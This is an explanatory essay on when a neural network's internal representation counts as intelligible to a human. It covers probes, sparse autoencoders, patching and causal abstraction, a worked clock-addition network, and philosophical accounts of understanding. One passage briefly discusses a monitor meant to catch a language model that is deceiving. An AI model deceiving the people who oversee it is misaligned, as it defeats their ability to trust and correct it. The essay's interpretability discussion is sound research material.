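# When a model's internal representation counts as intelligible to a human

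## What it means to ask whether a representation is intelligible

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, so nobody writes the steps that turn an input into an output. The engineers who build a language model (a network that continues text) choose its architecture and training data, but in almost all cases they do not know how the finished model gets from a question to an answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) defines it as explaining what AI systems are doing "in terms a human can understand". Mechanistic interpretability, the branch relevant here, looks for such explanations in the network's internal workings.

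Researchers in this branch often report finding something inside a network that people can understand, such as a circle on which the months of the year lie in order. What they mean by "understand" is less settled, partly because the human in Chalmers's definition could be anybody. He reserves "explainability" for explanations aimed at ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis, and uses "interpretability" in a narrower sense for explanations aimed at theorists, which can be quite technical. A theorist may well understand an explanation that the patient cannot.

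### Representations, and the parts that researchers cut them into

When a network processes an input, each of its units takes a numerical value, called its activation. In a large language model, a layer passes on thousands of these numbers for every word or piece of a word. One can picture this list of numbers as a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each number. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information the network can use.

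Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that machine-learning researchers sometimes call any intermediate pattern of activation a representation. Philosophers prefer a stricter sense, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode something about the world outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A pattern that varies with the month but that no later part of the network uses is a representation only in the loose sense.

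A feature is one of the components into which researchers decompose a representation. Researchers first hoped that single neurons would be features, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. They now usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, and its activation on a given input is how far the input's representation lies along that direction. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give the example of a direction that represents the Golden Gate Bridge across languages, paraphrases and images. Some features need more than one direction, such as the hours on a clock face, which need two dimensions to form a circle.

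There is no agreed definition of "feature". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, requires that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and that the feature be causally relevant to that concept. A structure that meets both requirements may still be only one of many in the network that correspond to the concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that the word is applied to neurons, directions and the nodes of larger circuits, and attributes this to real disagreement about the level at which to study a network.

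To find a feature for a concept they already have in mind, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input and predicts, say, whether a picture shows a cat. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about cats. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Their probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activity, including whether a black tile lay on square e4. But probes detect correlation, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that one can train a successful probe on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Probes are also limited to the concepts researchers think to look for.

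Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing a concept in advance. It is a second, smaller network trained to reproduce the activations of the network they are studying, after passing them through a very wide middle layer in which nearly every unit must be zero. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once, so a wide, mostly inactive layer might separate them. Each unit in the middle layer corresponds to a direction in the original activation space. Someone then looks at the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and writes down what they seem to have in common.

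The best-known case is Anthropic's 2024 work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Chalmers reports that the largest autoencoder had 34 million middle units, with about 100 active at any moment, and that just under half of the units seemed interpretable. He adds that Claude itself did the interpreting, which complicates the figure. Autoencoders also reproduce a model's activations inexactly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the real activations with a 16-million-unit autoencoder's output, and the model's text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A person could understand every unit of such an autoencoder and still miss much of what the network does.

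To test whether a representation affects a model's output or only correlates with it, researchers intervene, which means they deliberately change the representation and observe what happens. They may delete a pattern (ablation) or overwrite it with the pattern from another input (patching). If they run a model on "the capital of France is" and patch in activations from "the capital of Italy is", they can see which parts of the network change the answer from Paris to Rome. They can also strengthen or weaken a feature to change the output (steering). When Anthropic's researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. In the Othello network, changing the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one led to moves consistent with a white tile there, which is much better evidence than the probe alone that the network uses the pattern.

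### A network that adds hours

Suppose we know everything about a small network that adds hours on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 plus 5 gives 2. The network gives each hour a position on each of two circles. On the first, the 30-degree circle, hour *n* lies at 30*n* degrees, so the hours are in order, as on a clock face. On the second, the 150-degree circle, hour *n* lies at 150*n* degrees, so each hour is five-twelfths of a turn past the previous one.

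The network adds hours by adding angles. On the 30-degree circle, hour 9 lies at 270 degrees and hour 5 at 150. The sum is 420, which is the same position as 60, where hour 2 lies. On the 150-degree circle, hour 9 lies at 270 degrees and hour 5 at 30. The sum is 300, which is where hour 2 lies on that circle.

Each of the twelve hours then gets a score. The score is the cosine of the hour's angular distance from the true answer on the 30-degree circle, plus the cosine of its angular distance on the 150-degree circle. The cosine is 1 when two positions coincide, 0 when they are a quarter-turn apart and −1 when they are opposite. The hour with the highest score is the output.

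| Hours off from the true answer | Cosine on the 30-degree circle | Cosine on the 150-degree circle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer scores highest, at 2, so the network always gets the sum right. But answers that are two hours off score 1, while answers that are only one hour off score 0.

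The second circle helps the clock network separate the right answer from its neighbours. On the 30-degree circle alone, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.87. Queloz and Beckmann explain that a slowly turning circle gives a flat peak that is hard to locate, a faster one gives a sharper peak but adds false ones, and summing several circles keeps the peak they all share. In the clock network, the 150-degree circle has false peaks of 0.87 five hours from the right answer, and adding the 30-degree circle cancels them exactly.

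The example is invented but the design is not. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers (the kind of network that language models are built on) to add numbers that start again from zero at 113. The network in their main experiment, which saw 30% of the possible pairs in training, had placed the numbers on circles turning at five different speeds. Its score for a candidate *c*, given the inputs *a* and *b*, was close to

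score(*c*) ≈ Σ α<sub>k</sub> cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where *k* runs over the five speeds and α<sub>k</sub> is a weight for each. This formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores. Put 12 in place of 113, let *k* be 1 and 5, set both weights to 1, and the result is the clock network. Nanda and colleagues also intervened. When they removed the five speeds, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others it slightly improved.

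### Pattern, description and behaviour

Someone who calls the clock network intelligible could be referring to the pattern in the network, a person's description of that pattern, or the behaviour the pattern produces. The pattern here is the two circles and the positions on them. The description may be a formula, a drawing of two dials, or a sentence about adding angles and choosing the hour on which the dials agree.

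Predicting a model's answers is weak evidence that a person understands the representation behind them. Anyone who can read a clock can predict that the model will answer 2 for 9 plus 5, without knowing about the circles in its representation. A lookup table with 144 entries would give the same answers without any circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that networks trained with different settings can learn qualitatively different mechanisms for this task.

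People easily confuse a pattern with its description, partly because of the vocabulary. Williams and colleagues observe that "feature" sometimes refers to a component of the model and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property its content. The confusion matters here because familiar content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, can make the vehicle seem familiar too, even when the vehicle is a direction with thousands of coordinates about which hardly anybody knows anything else. A name for the content is a very short description of the vehicle, which may or may not be enough to make the vehicle intelligible.

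Intelligibility also depends on how a pattern is described. One could write the clock network's pattern as four columns of decimals, the horizontal and vertical coordinates on each circle, with 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and 0.5 for hour 1 and 0.5, 0.87, 0.5 and −0.87 for hour 2. The table would contain the whole pattern, but most readers would never think of a clock. It therefore makes sense to call a pattern intelligible only to a particular person under a particular description. Williams and colleagues take a related view of how to divide a network into parts. They doubt that there is one true decomposition, and would judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

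### Intelligible, accurate, useful

A description is accurate if it is true of the network, and a clear description can be inaccurate. Sharkey and colleagues note that looking for what the most strongly activating inputs have in common often yields a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. They also cite a study of the language model BERT in which human annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example in its title, where the label "coffee" is clear but does not cover coffins.

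*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives a more instructive example, similar to the clock. Earlier researchers had found that language models represent months and weekdays on circles. Nanda and colleagues' findings in small networks suggested that a model asked for the month six months after August moves six steps round the month circle, a process anybody can picture. Feucht and colleagues tested this hypothesis on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, which correctly answers 82% of such questions about months when the step is at most a year.

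Probes found the month circle where the month's name appears in the text. The model does the adding elsewhere, at the last word of the question in layer 18, and the probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. In patching experiments, when the researchers copied the relevant activity from the prompt "6+8=" into any question about months, the model tended to output February, about as reliably as it answers such questions unaided. When they copied activity from "six months after August" into a plain addition, it tended to output 14 or 114. So the model adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base ten, then turns 14 into February. The circles it uses for the sum have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of twelve months. In layer 18, 28 neurons do most of the adding, and switching them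 off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

Both descriptions predict February, and someone who believed in the month circle would predict the model's answers to ordinary month questions just as well as someone who knew about the base-ten sum. Interventions distinguish the two descriptions. A sum of 3 and a sum of 15 both mean March, so they occupy the same position on the month circle, but when patched into an addition prompt they always led to different numbers. The base-ten description also better explains the model's mistakes, most of which occur on questions that run past the end of the year. For questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching still produced the correct sum in 63% of trials, so in many of these cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how this conversion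 happens, and they caution against assuming that other models work the same way.

A description is useful if it helps somebody with a task, and it may help without being accurate about the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues discuss a monitor that cannot tell whether a model is recognising deception in a text or doing the processing that causes it to deceive. The monitor would often be wrong as an account of how deception comes about, but it could still help people catch a model that is deceiving. Conversely, a complete list of the clock network's weights would be accurate, but it would not help someone who wants to know why a wrong answer two hours off scores higher than one an hour off.

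Some definitions do not separate these qualities. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. Because of the "or", an engineer who can steer a model as she wants but cannot predict what it will do next counts as understanding it. This definition may suit a field with engineering aims, but it leaves open what she has grasped about the representation she is steering.

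### The question in dispute

Most of these worries don't apply to the clock network, because the two-circle description is true by construction and the behaviour is simple arithmetic. The remaining question is which ability, shown by whom, would justify saying that a person understands the representation. On one account, she understands it if she can imagine altering a circle and say correctly what would change. On a rival account, she understands it if she can foresee its characteristic behaviour without working anything out. Someone working patiently with the formula and a pencil might manage the first, and someone good at reading dials might manage the second, but it isn't obvious that either could do both. It also isn't obvious whose success should count, since a trigonometry teacher and a person who has only ever used a clock to tell the time may do very differently with the same two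 circles.

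## The view that understanding is manipulating and answering what-if questions

The manipulation account comes from a theory of causal explanation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward proposed that one thing explains another if intervening on the first would predictably change the second. A good explanation therefore lets a person answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, repeats an example by Stephen Grimm that fits the theory well. A woman finds her refrigerator warm, notices that it is unplugged, and thinks she understands why it stopped. But it stopped because of a short circuit, and somebody then unplugged it for fear of fire. She would be wrong about what would happen if she plugged it back in.

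Siegel (2024) points out in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* that Woodward, though writing about explanation, held that explanations of this kind also provide understanding. Other philosophers have since turned this into a claim about what understanding is.

### Understanding as an ability

In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015) define understanding as the ability to make correct what-if inferences about a phenomenon. The more such inferences a person can make, and the more precise they are, the more she understands. She may therefore understand one aspect of a phenomenon and not another. They don't count the feeling of understanding, and cite psychological studies in which people overestimated how deeply they understood things. They think the only way to find out how well someone understands is to see which inferences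 she gets right.

This makes the account attractive for interpretability. We can ask a researcher what deleting one of the two circles in the clock network would do, then delete it and compare the result with her prediction, whereas we can't observe her understanding directly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that researchers can record and change almost anything inside an artificial network, which neuroscientists can only imagine doing to a brain.

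Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also let people use external aids. Their main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of agents live on a checkerboard and move to a random empty square whenever they dislike the mix of their neighbours. If all the agents want to be in the majority, segregation is easy to foresee. But the board also tends to become segregated if they only want to avoid being in a small minority, say less than a third. Hardly anybody could work this out unaided, because each move changes the neighbourhood for others. A board or a computer program makes it manageable, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski conclude that the understanding belongs to the person and the model together.

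Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as Representation Manipulability*, argues that to understand something is to have a representation of it that one could mentally manipulate in useful ways. (He means a representation in the person's mind, not a pattern in a network.) Being able to manipulate the representation should also put a person in a position to manipulate the thing itself if nothing interferes. Which manipulations are useful depends on the situation. In Wilkenfeld's example, which Søndergaard quotes, a student with a good mark in a school calculus exam may count as understanding calculus when she applies for a summer internship but not when she applies for a professorship.

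People who hold this view disagree about accuracy. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require the inferences to be correct. Søndergaard drops accuracy as a separate requirement and asks only whether a person can use what she has in her head to satisfy the interests at stake. Someone might wrongly believe, for example, that Llama-3.1-8B adds months on a circle. If she only wants to predict its answers to ordinary month questions, her belief works well, and by Søndergaard's standard she seems to understand. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard, she understands something about the answers but very little about the mechanism, because she would be wrong about what patching does. Their standard is better for judging whether a representation is intelligible, since the person is supposed to be right about the representation.

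### A definition for AI systems

Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, apply the idea to AI. They call a model intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how changing a feature (an input variable, such as a patient's age) would change the model's output, and can reliably modify that response.

One example is a simple model that judges whether a text is positive or negative by adding up a weight for each word. With thousands of words, a person couldn't do the sum in her head, but she can look up the weight for "awful" and say what would happen if the writer had left it out. Another example is a model by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia by adding up 56 components, each of which a doctor can inspect as a graph or a heat map. The graph for asthma showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted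 risk, the opposite of what doctors would expect. This was probably because asthma patients had received prompt and aggressive treatment. A doctor who sees the graph can say what the model would predict for the same patient without asthma, and she can correct the model by setting the asthma term to zero.

Weld and Bansal prefer this definition to simulatability, the ability to predict a model's output for a given input. They argue that anybody who can simulate a model can also predict the effect of a change, but that the converse does not hold. The first claim is true for changes to the input, because one can simulate the model twice and compare the outputs, but not for changes to internal features. Someone who can predict every answer of the clock network because she can read a clock might not know what deleting the second circle would do.

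### Varying a picture and editing a network

"Manipulate" can mean two things here. A person can vary a picture in her head or on paper, for example by imagining one of the dials gone and working out what the other would do alone. A researcher can also edit a network's activations with software and watch the output. The manipulation account is about the ability to predict what a change would do, and editing the network shows whether the prediction was right.

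Allowing external aids, as Kuorikoski and Ylikoski do, could make this standard too easy to meet. Suppose a person has a laptop with the clock network and a patching tool, so she can answer any what-if question about the network by making the change and running it. If she and the laptop count as one unit, every representation in every network is intelligible to anyone who can operate the software, and calling a representation intelligible becomes uninformative.

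Kuorikoski and Ylikoski have an answer to this, although they were not writing about neural networks. They insist that "Models are arguments, not experiments", meaning that a model helps a person get from assumptions to a conclusion. Running the edited network is an experiment on the thing she is supposed to understand. They also distinguish understanding a model from understanding something with it, and hold that the second requires the first. In a what-if test, she could therefore fairly use a formula, a pencil or a drawing of two dials, as long as she understands it, but not the network.

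### Deleting a circle

If somebody deletes the 150-degree circle from the clock network, the network still answers every question correctly, because the right answer still scores highest on the remaining circle. But the gap between the right answer and the runner-up falls from 1 to about 0.13. In the intact network, the runners-up are two hours off, so random noise in the scores would most easily turn a 2 into a 12 or a 4. After the deletion, noise would most easily turn a 2 into a 1 or a 3.

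The deletion makes a difference but does not ruin the network's arithmetic. To predict this, a person has to know that the second circle lowers the scores of the right answer's neighbours. The same knowledge lets them answer other what-if questions. The table gives the results for 9 plus 5, where "overwriting" means giving hour 9 the position of hour 10 on one circle and leaving its position on the other unchanged.

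| Change to the network | Answer | Runner-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 and 4 | 1 |
| Deleting the 150-degree circle | 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.13 |
| Deleting the 30-degree circle | 2 | 7 and 9 | 0.13 |
| Doubling the weight of the 150-degree circle | 2 | 12 and 4 | 1.5 |
| Overwriting hour 9 on the 150-degree circle | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overwriting hour 9 on the 30-degree circle | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

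In the last two rows, where one circle points to 2 and the other to 3, the 150-degree circle determines the answer, because an answer one hour off scores 1.87 points lower on that circle and only 0.13 lower on the other. Someone who thinks of the 30-degree circle as the real clock and the other as a minor correction would get both rows wrong.

Such deletions matter more in real networks. If a network does addition that wraps around to 0 at 113, as in Nanda and colleagues' experiments, and keeps only one circle with a weight of 1, the right answer scores only about 0.0015 higher than the runner-up, so almost any noise would change the network's answer.

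### Checking what-if claims with causal abstraction

A description of a trained network implies what would happen if parts of the network were changed, and researchers have to check whether these implications are true. Causal abstraction is a formal way to do this. Researchers write down a simple algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and test whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

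Geiger and colleagues, who share Woodward's view of explanation, give a small example that compares an algorithm with a neural network. The algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal, then whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if the two checks agree and 0 if they don't. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, one unit's activation is the first input minus the second, or zero if that is negative. Another unit does the same with the subtraction reversed. Their activations are equal only if the two inputs are equal, so the pair matches the algorithm's first check. The other two units match the second check in the same way.

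To test the match, one can swap a value from one run into another:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on 0, 0, 1, 0. The first pair is equal and the second is not, so the checks disagree and the algorithm outputs 0.
2. Run both on an input whose first pair is unequal, such as 1, 0, 0, 0. Record the result of the algorithm's first check and the activations of the two matching units.
3. Go back to 0, 0, 1, 0. Overwrite the algorithm's first check with the recorded result, and the two units with the recorded activations.
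4. Let both runs finish. Both of the algorithm's checks now come out as "unequal", so they agree and its output becomes 1. If the match is right, the network's output changes in the same way.

It does, and Geiger and colleagues report that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, which requires the match to hold for every change to the matched parts. In symbols,

τ(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>),

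where *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the network with a change *i*, *H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub> is the algorithm with the corresponding change, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. The algorithm and the network then agree about what would happen under these changes as well as about what does happen. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives the standard definition of the matching. One divides the network's variables into blocks, with a block for each variable of the algorithm and optionally one for leftovers, and gives each matched block a rule that turns its activations into a value. Many different activations may yield the same value.

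A few successful swaps are weak evidence for a claim about where a network stores something, as the clock network shows. Suppose someone claims that the network stores the first hour of a sum only on the 150-degree circle. She tests this on 9 plus 5 by replacing hour 9 on that circle with hour 10, and gets 3, as her claim implies. If she replaces hour 9 with hour 3 instead, she should get 8, the answer to 3 plus 5, but the network gives a tie between 1 and 3. Every swap works if she replaces the hour on both circles at once.

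Causal abstraction is a relation between a network and an algorithm, and it can hold even if nobody understands either. If it holds and a person can reason about the algorithm, her conclusions carry over to the network, at least for changes to the parts that correspond to something in the algorithm. In Geiger and colleagues' example, nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer, so someone who knows only the algorithm cannot say what would happen if a researcher switched off a unit there. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would conclude that she understands part of the network.

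### A memorised table of interventions

Suppose a person with an extraordinary memory learns a table of swaps for the clock network. There are 144 sums, and in each one the first hour can be moved to any of twelve positions on the 150-degree circle, which makes 1,728 cases. She memorizes the answer to every case without knowing that there are any circles. It seems absurd to say that she understands the representation, yet she can answer as many of these what-if questions correctly as someone who does. The problem is worse if external aids are allowed, because then she could look up the answers without memorizing them.

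A defender of the account can reply that the memoriser can answer only a narrow range of what-if questions. She can't use her table to work out what happens if the 150-degree circle loses a third of its weight. Someone who knows how the scores arise can work out the answer for any fraction, and no finite table covers them all. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that understanding means being able to put knowledge to use, not just memorising truths. They also expect a person who understands a model to be able to adapt it to new situations. So on their view the memoriser understands only a little.

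This reply seems right, but it relies on the two people differing in range. Siegel argues that understanding can differ even when range is the same. His example comes from David Lewis, who imagines writing a letter of recommendation that gets somebody a job. At the new job the candidate meets a partner, and eventually they have grandchildren. One account says that the letter led to the job, the job to the partner, and the partner to children and grandchildren. Another says that the letter caused the grandchildren to exist, and adds that Lewis wrote it because he liked the candidate's dissertation, that it went by post, and that a member of the hiring committee admired Lewis. Siegel holds that the two accounts answer the same number of what-if questions about the grandchildren, but that only the first makes their existence understandable. He thinks the first account adds a state of mind like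 that of following a story and seeing how each event bears on the ending.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could answer that the first account covers more important questions, since they say that some gains in understanding are more valuable than others. They also treat how easily a person can draw inferences from an explanation as one dimension of its power. But if importance and ease count, counting correct answers is no longer enough, and somebody has to decide which questions matter. This is less troubling than it sounds for a network's representation, because we can wait until a person has finished learning and then ask her what-if questions about changes she has not met before, which the memoriser would fail to answer. The formula is also much shorter than her table, and some philosophers think this is the difference that matters.

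### Steering without knowing why

An engineer could steer Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature while knowing only which setting to turn up. She can reliably make the model talk about the bridge, and she correctly predicts that a higher setting will make it do so more. She has no idea what the feature does inside the model or why amplifying it works. If manipulating something is understanding it, she seems to understand the feature.

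Kuorikoski and Ylikoski discuss a similar situation in the social sciences, where many researchers run simulations that others have written. Such a researcher can get results without understanding how the simulation works. She cannot say what would happen if someone changed part of it, or which cases it is suitable for. The engineer is in much the same position. She could only guess what amplifying the bridge feature would do to the model's answer to a question about another bridge, or what would happen if a later layer did not use the feature. On this account, her one correct inference gives her only a small amount of understanding.

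Wilkenfeld's version excludes more of what the engineer does, because turning a setting is not a mental manipulation. She would need something in her head that she could vary to work out how to act on the model. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart adds that understanding takes skills and not just abilities. A skill, for him, is something a person can learn, has some control over using, and is responsible for having. An engineer who tried features at random until one worked has gained an ability, but it is doubtful that she has a skill in Stuart's sense.

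Weld and Bansal's definition also helps because it requires both prediction and control. An engineer who can steer a model but cannot predict what else her steering will change meets only the control requirement. I would not separate the two requirements too sharply, though, since she can usually predict the one effect she is steering for.

Correctly predicting the effect of changing a model is little evidence of understanding unless the prediction also covers side effects. Researchers have measured how often features that people can describe fail to steer a model as the description suggests.

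### A mapping that matches anything

A causal abstraction check depends on how one matches the algorithm to the network. In Geiger and colleagues' small example, each variable corresponds to its own pair of units. Large networks usually spread information over many units, so researchers first re-describe the activations in new coordinates and look for the variable there. Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains these coordinates to make swaps in the network produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure how often this works on held-out swaps. The new coordinates are normally a rotation of the old ones, which assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions in activation space.

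In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under a few fairly mild assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must preserve all the information about the input, and for each output, every layer must have some activation that produces it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, a powerful enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that make the network do the same, so the mapping performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

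Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. One task asked language models to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names recur. With a complex mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size tested, even before training, when the models had random weights and could not do the task. In another experiment, which used a version of the equality task above, complex mappings reached over 80% on a network with random weights.

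A person who relied on such a match would believe that an untrained model tracks the order of names, and she would answer what-if questions about swaps correctly. One reply is to test the mapping on new material. The mapping failed when Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing. They suggest that this kind of generalisation may separate real insight into a network from memorised patterns. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the right things to examine. But in other experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, the mappings did generalise to unseen examples, so a researcher has to choose the new material carefully.

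Another reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. The theorem then no longer applies, and in the experiment with names, simple mappings followed the larger model's real performance more closely during training. But some networks appear to store information in more complicated ways, which a simple mapping would miss. Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

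Simplicity does not guarantee a true match either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female but connects to nothing later, so it cannot affect the output. A swap along the direction halfway between this unit and the direction for number can still change the verb. If male subjects are at −1 and female subjects at 1 on the gender unit, and singular subjects are at −0.5 and plural ones at 0.5 on the number direction, then "the man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is at (1, −0.5). The halfway direction measures the sum of the two numbers, which is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. If a researcher copies the woman's sum into the man's sentence and leaves the difference between the two numbers alone,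 the result is (0, 0.5), which makes the subject plural, so the model writes "are".

By construction, the model does not use gender to choose the verb, although it appears to. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found such spurious features in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description.

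On the manipulation account, a person therefore needs to understand the mapping as well as the algorithm. Someone who knows only that a direction carries "gender" and that swapping along it changes the verb will wrongly expect flipping the gender unit alone to change the verb. If she also knows that the direction is half gender and half number, she can work out that the swap changes the verb because it also changes the number.

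## The view that understanding is anticipating behaviour without calculation

On the anticipation account, a network's representation is intelligible to a person who can foresee its characteristic behaviour without exact calculation. This calls for quicker understanding than a what-if test, in which a person may take as long as she likes and use a formula and a pencil. The account applies to networks an idea that physicists often use to describe understanding. Richard Feynman, following Paul Dirac, held that we understand an equation if we can tell what its solutions will be like without solving it.

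### The criterion

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks developed the idea in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), and de Regt expanded it in a 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of the book, gives the exact wording. A scientific theory T, in at least one of its representations, is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they are able to "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". ("Representations" here are ways of presenting a theory, such as an equation or a diagram.)

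The criterion goes back to Werner Heisenberg's 1927 paper on the uncertainty principle. He wrote that we understand a theory intuitively when we can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have checked that it leads to no contradictions. Critics had complained that nobody could picture what his version of quantum mechanics described. By Heisenberg's definition, a physicist could understand the theory without a picture, as long as she could see what to expect from it.

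A consequence is qualitative if it concerns the kind or direction of behaviour but not the amount, for example that a pressure will rise. It is characteristic if it is part of the behaviour the theory is meant to explain. The theory of gases implies that a sealed flask contains either an odd or an even number of molecules, but this consequence is not characteristic, because a person can understand the theory without noticing it.

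The context is mainly the scientists' skills. Kareem Khalifa, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that for de Regt, these skills determine which qualities of a theory make it intelligible to them. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin thought the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether we could make a mechanical model of it. Someone trained to think in wheels and springs could foresee a great deal with such a model. Mechanical models did not work for quantum theory, and physicists learned other ways to anticipate results. A theory can therefore be intelligible to one community and not to another, or become intelligible over time.

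In a passage that Lenhard (2005) quotes in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, de Regt and Dieks say that scientists need the skill to derive predictions or descriptions from a theory, in addition to knowing it. A student may know every equation in the textbook without knowing which terms matter in a given case. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt identifies understanding with a skill and no longer treats it as a special type of knowledge. He can therefore say that scientists gain understanding from highly unrealistic or even fictional models, since a person can use a model skilfully whether or not it is true.

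This emphasis on skill raises an old objection. Carl Hempel argued that philosophers of science should ignore understanding because it is relative to the people who give or receive an explanation, as de Regt recounts in *From Explanation to Understanding* (2019). De Regt accepts that understanding is relative to people but holds that it can still be assessed. Groups of physicists may differ in their ability to foresee what a theory implies, but anybody can check whether a group gets it right.

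### A gas in a closed vessel

The kinetic theory of gases shows how little calculation it can take to anticipate behaviour. It treats a gas as many molecules in rapid motion, whose impacts on the walls of the vessel produce the pressure. If someone heats a gas in a sealed, rigid vessel, the molecules move faster. They hit the walls harder, and because they cross the vessel sooner, they also hit them more often, so the pressure must rise. If she instead keeps the temperature constant and pushes in a piston, the molecules move as fast as before but have less far to travel between the walls, so they hit them more often and the pressure rises again.

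As Mendoza (1961) notes in *A sketch for a history of the kinetic theory of gases*, a very simple calculation gives the exact relation,

*pV* = ⅓ *Nmc*²,

where *p* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *N* the number of molecules, *m* the mass of each and *c*² the average of their squared speeds. Someone who reasons from moving molecules gets the directions right, since a smaller *V* or a larger *c* means a larger *p*. She would not get the factor of one third.

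Qualitative reasoning can also go further than the mathematics. Rudolf Clausius, who revived kinetic theory in the nineteenth century, restricted his strict deductions to ideal gases. According to *Revival of Kinetic Theory by Clausius*, he also described the molecules of a solid as vibrating about fixed positions, and those of a liquid as moving without completely separating from their neighbours. One would expect from this description alone that a liquid would flow but not expand to fill its vessel as a gas does.

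### Pictures, causes and unification as tools

The gas example relies on a picture and a chain of causes, but de Regt does not think that understanding always requires these. Lawler reports that de Regt's main examples of qualities that make a theory easier to use are visualisability, appeal to causes and unification. A theory need not have all of them, and communities differ in which ones they find helpful. According to Khalifa, de Regt examines nearly three centuries of physics and finds no single set of qualities that worked in every episode.

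A picture helps because a person can see several consequences in it at a glance. Causal reasoning lets her follow a change to its effect, as with the heated gas. Unification, or bringing many phenomena under a few patterns, helps her apply what she expects from familiar cases. For example, an engineer who has used a vernier scale, whose two sets of differently spaced marks line up in only one place, might see at once why the clock network has two circles.

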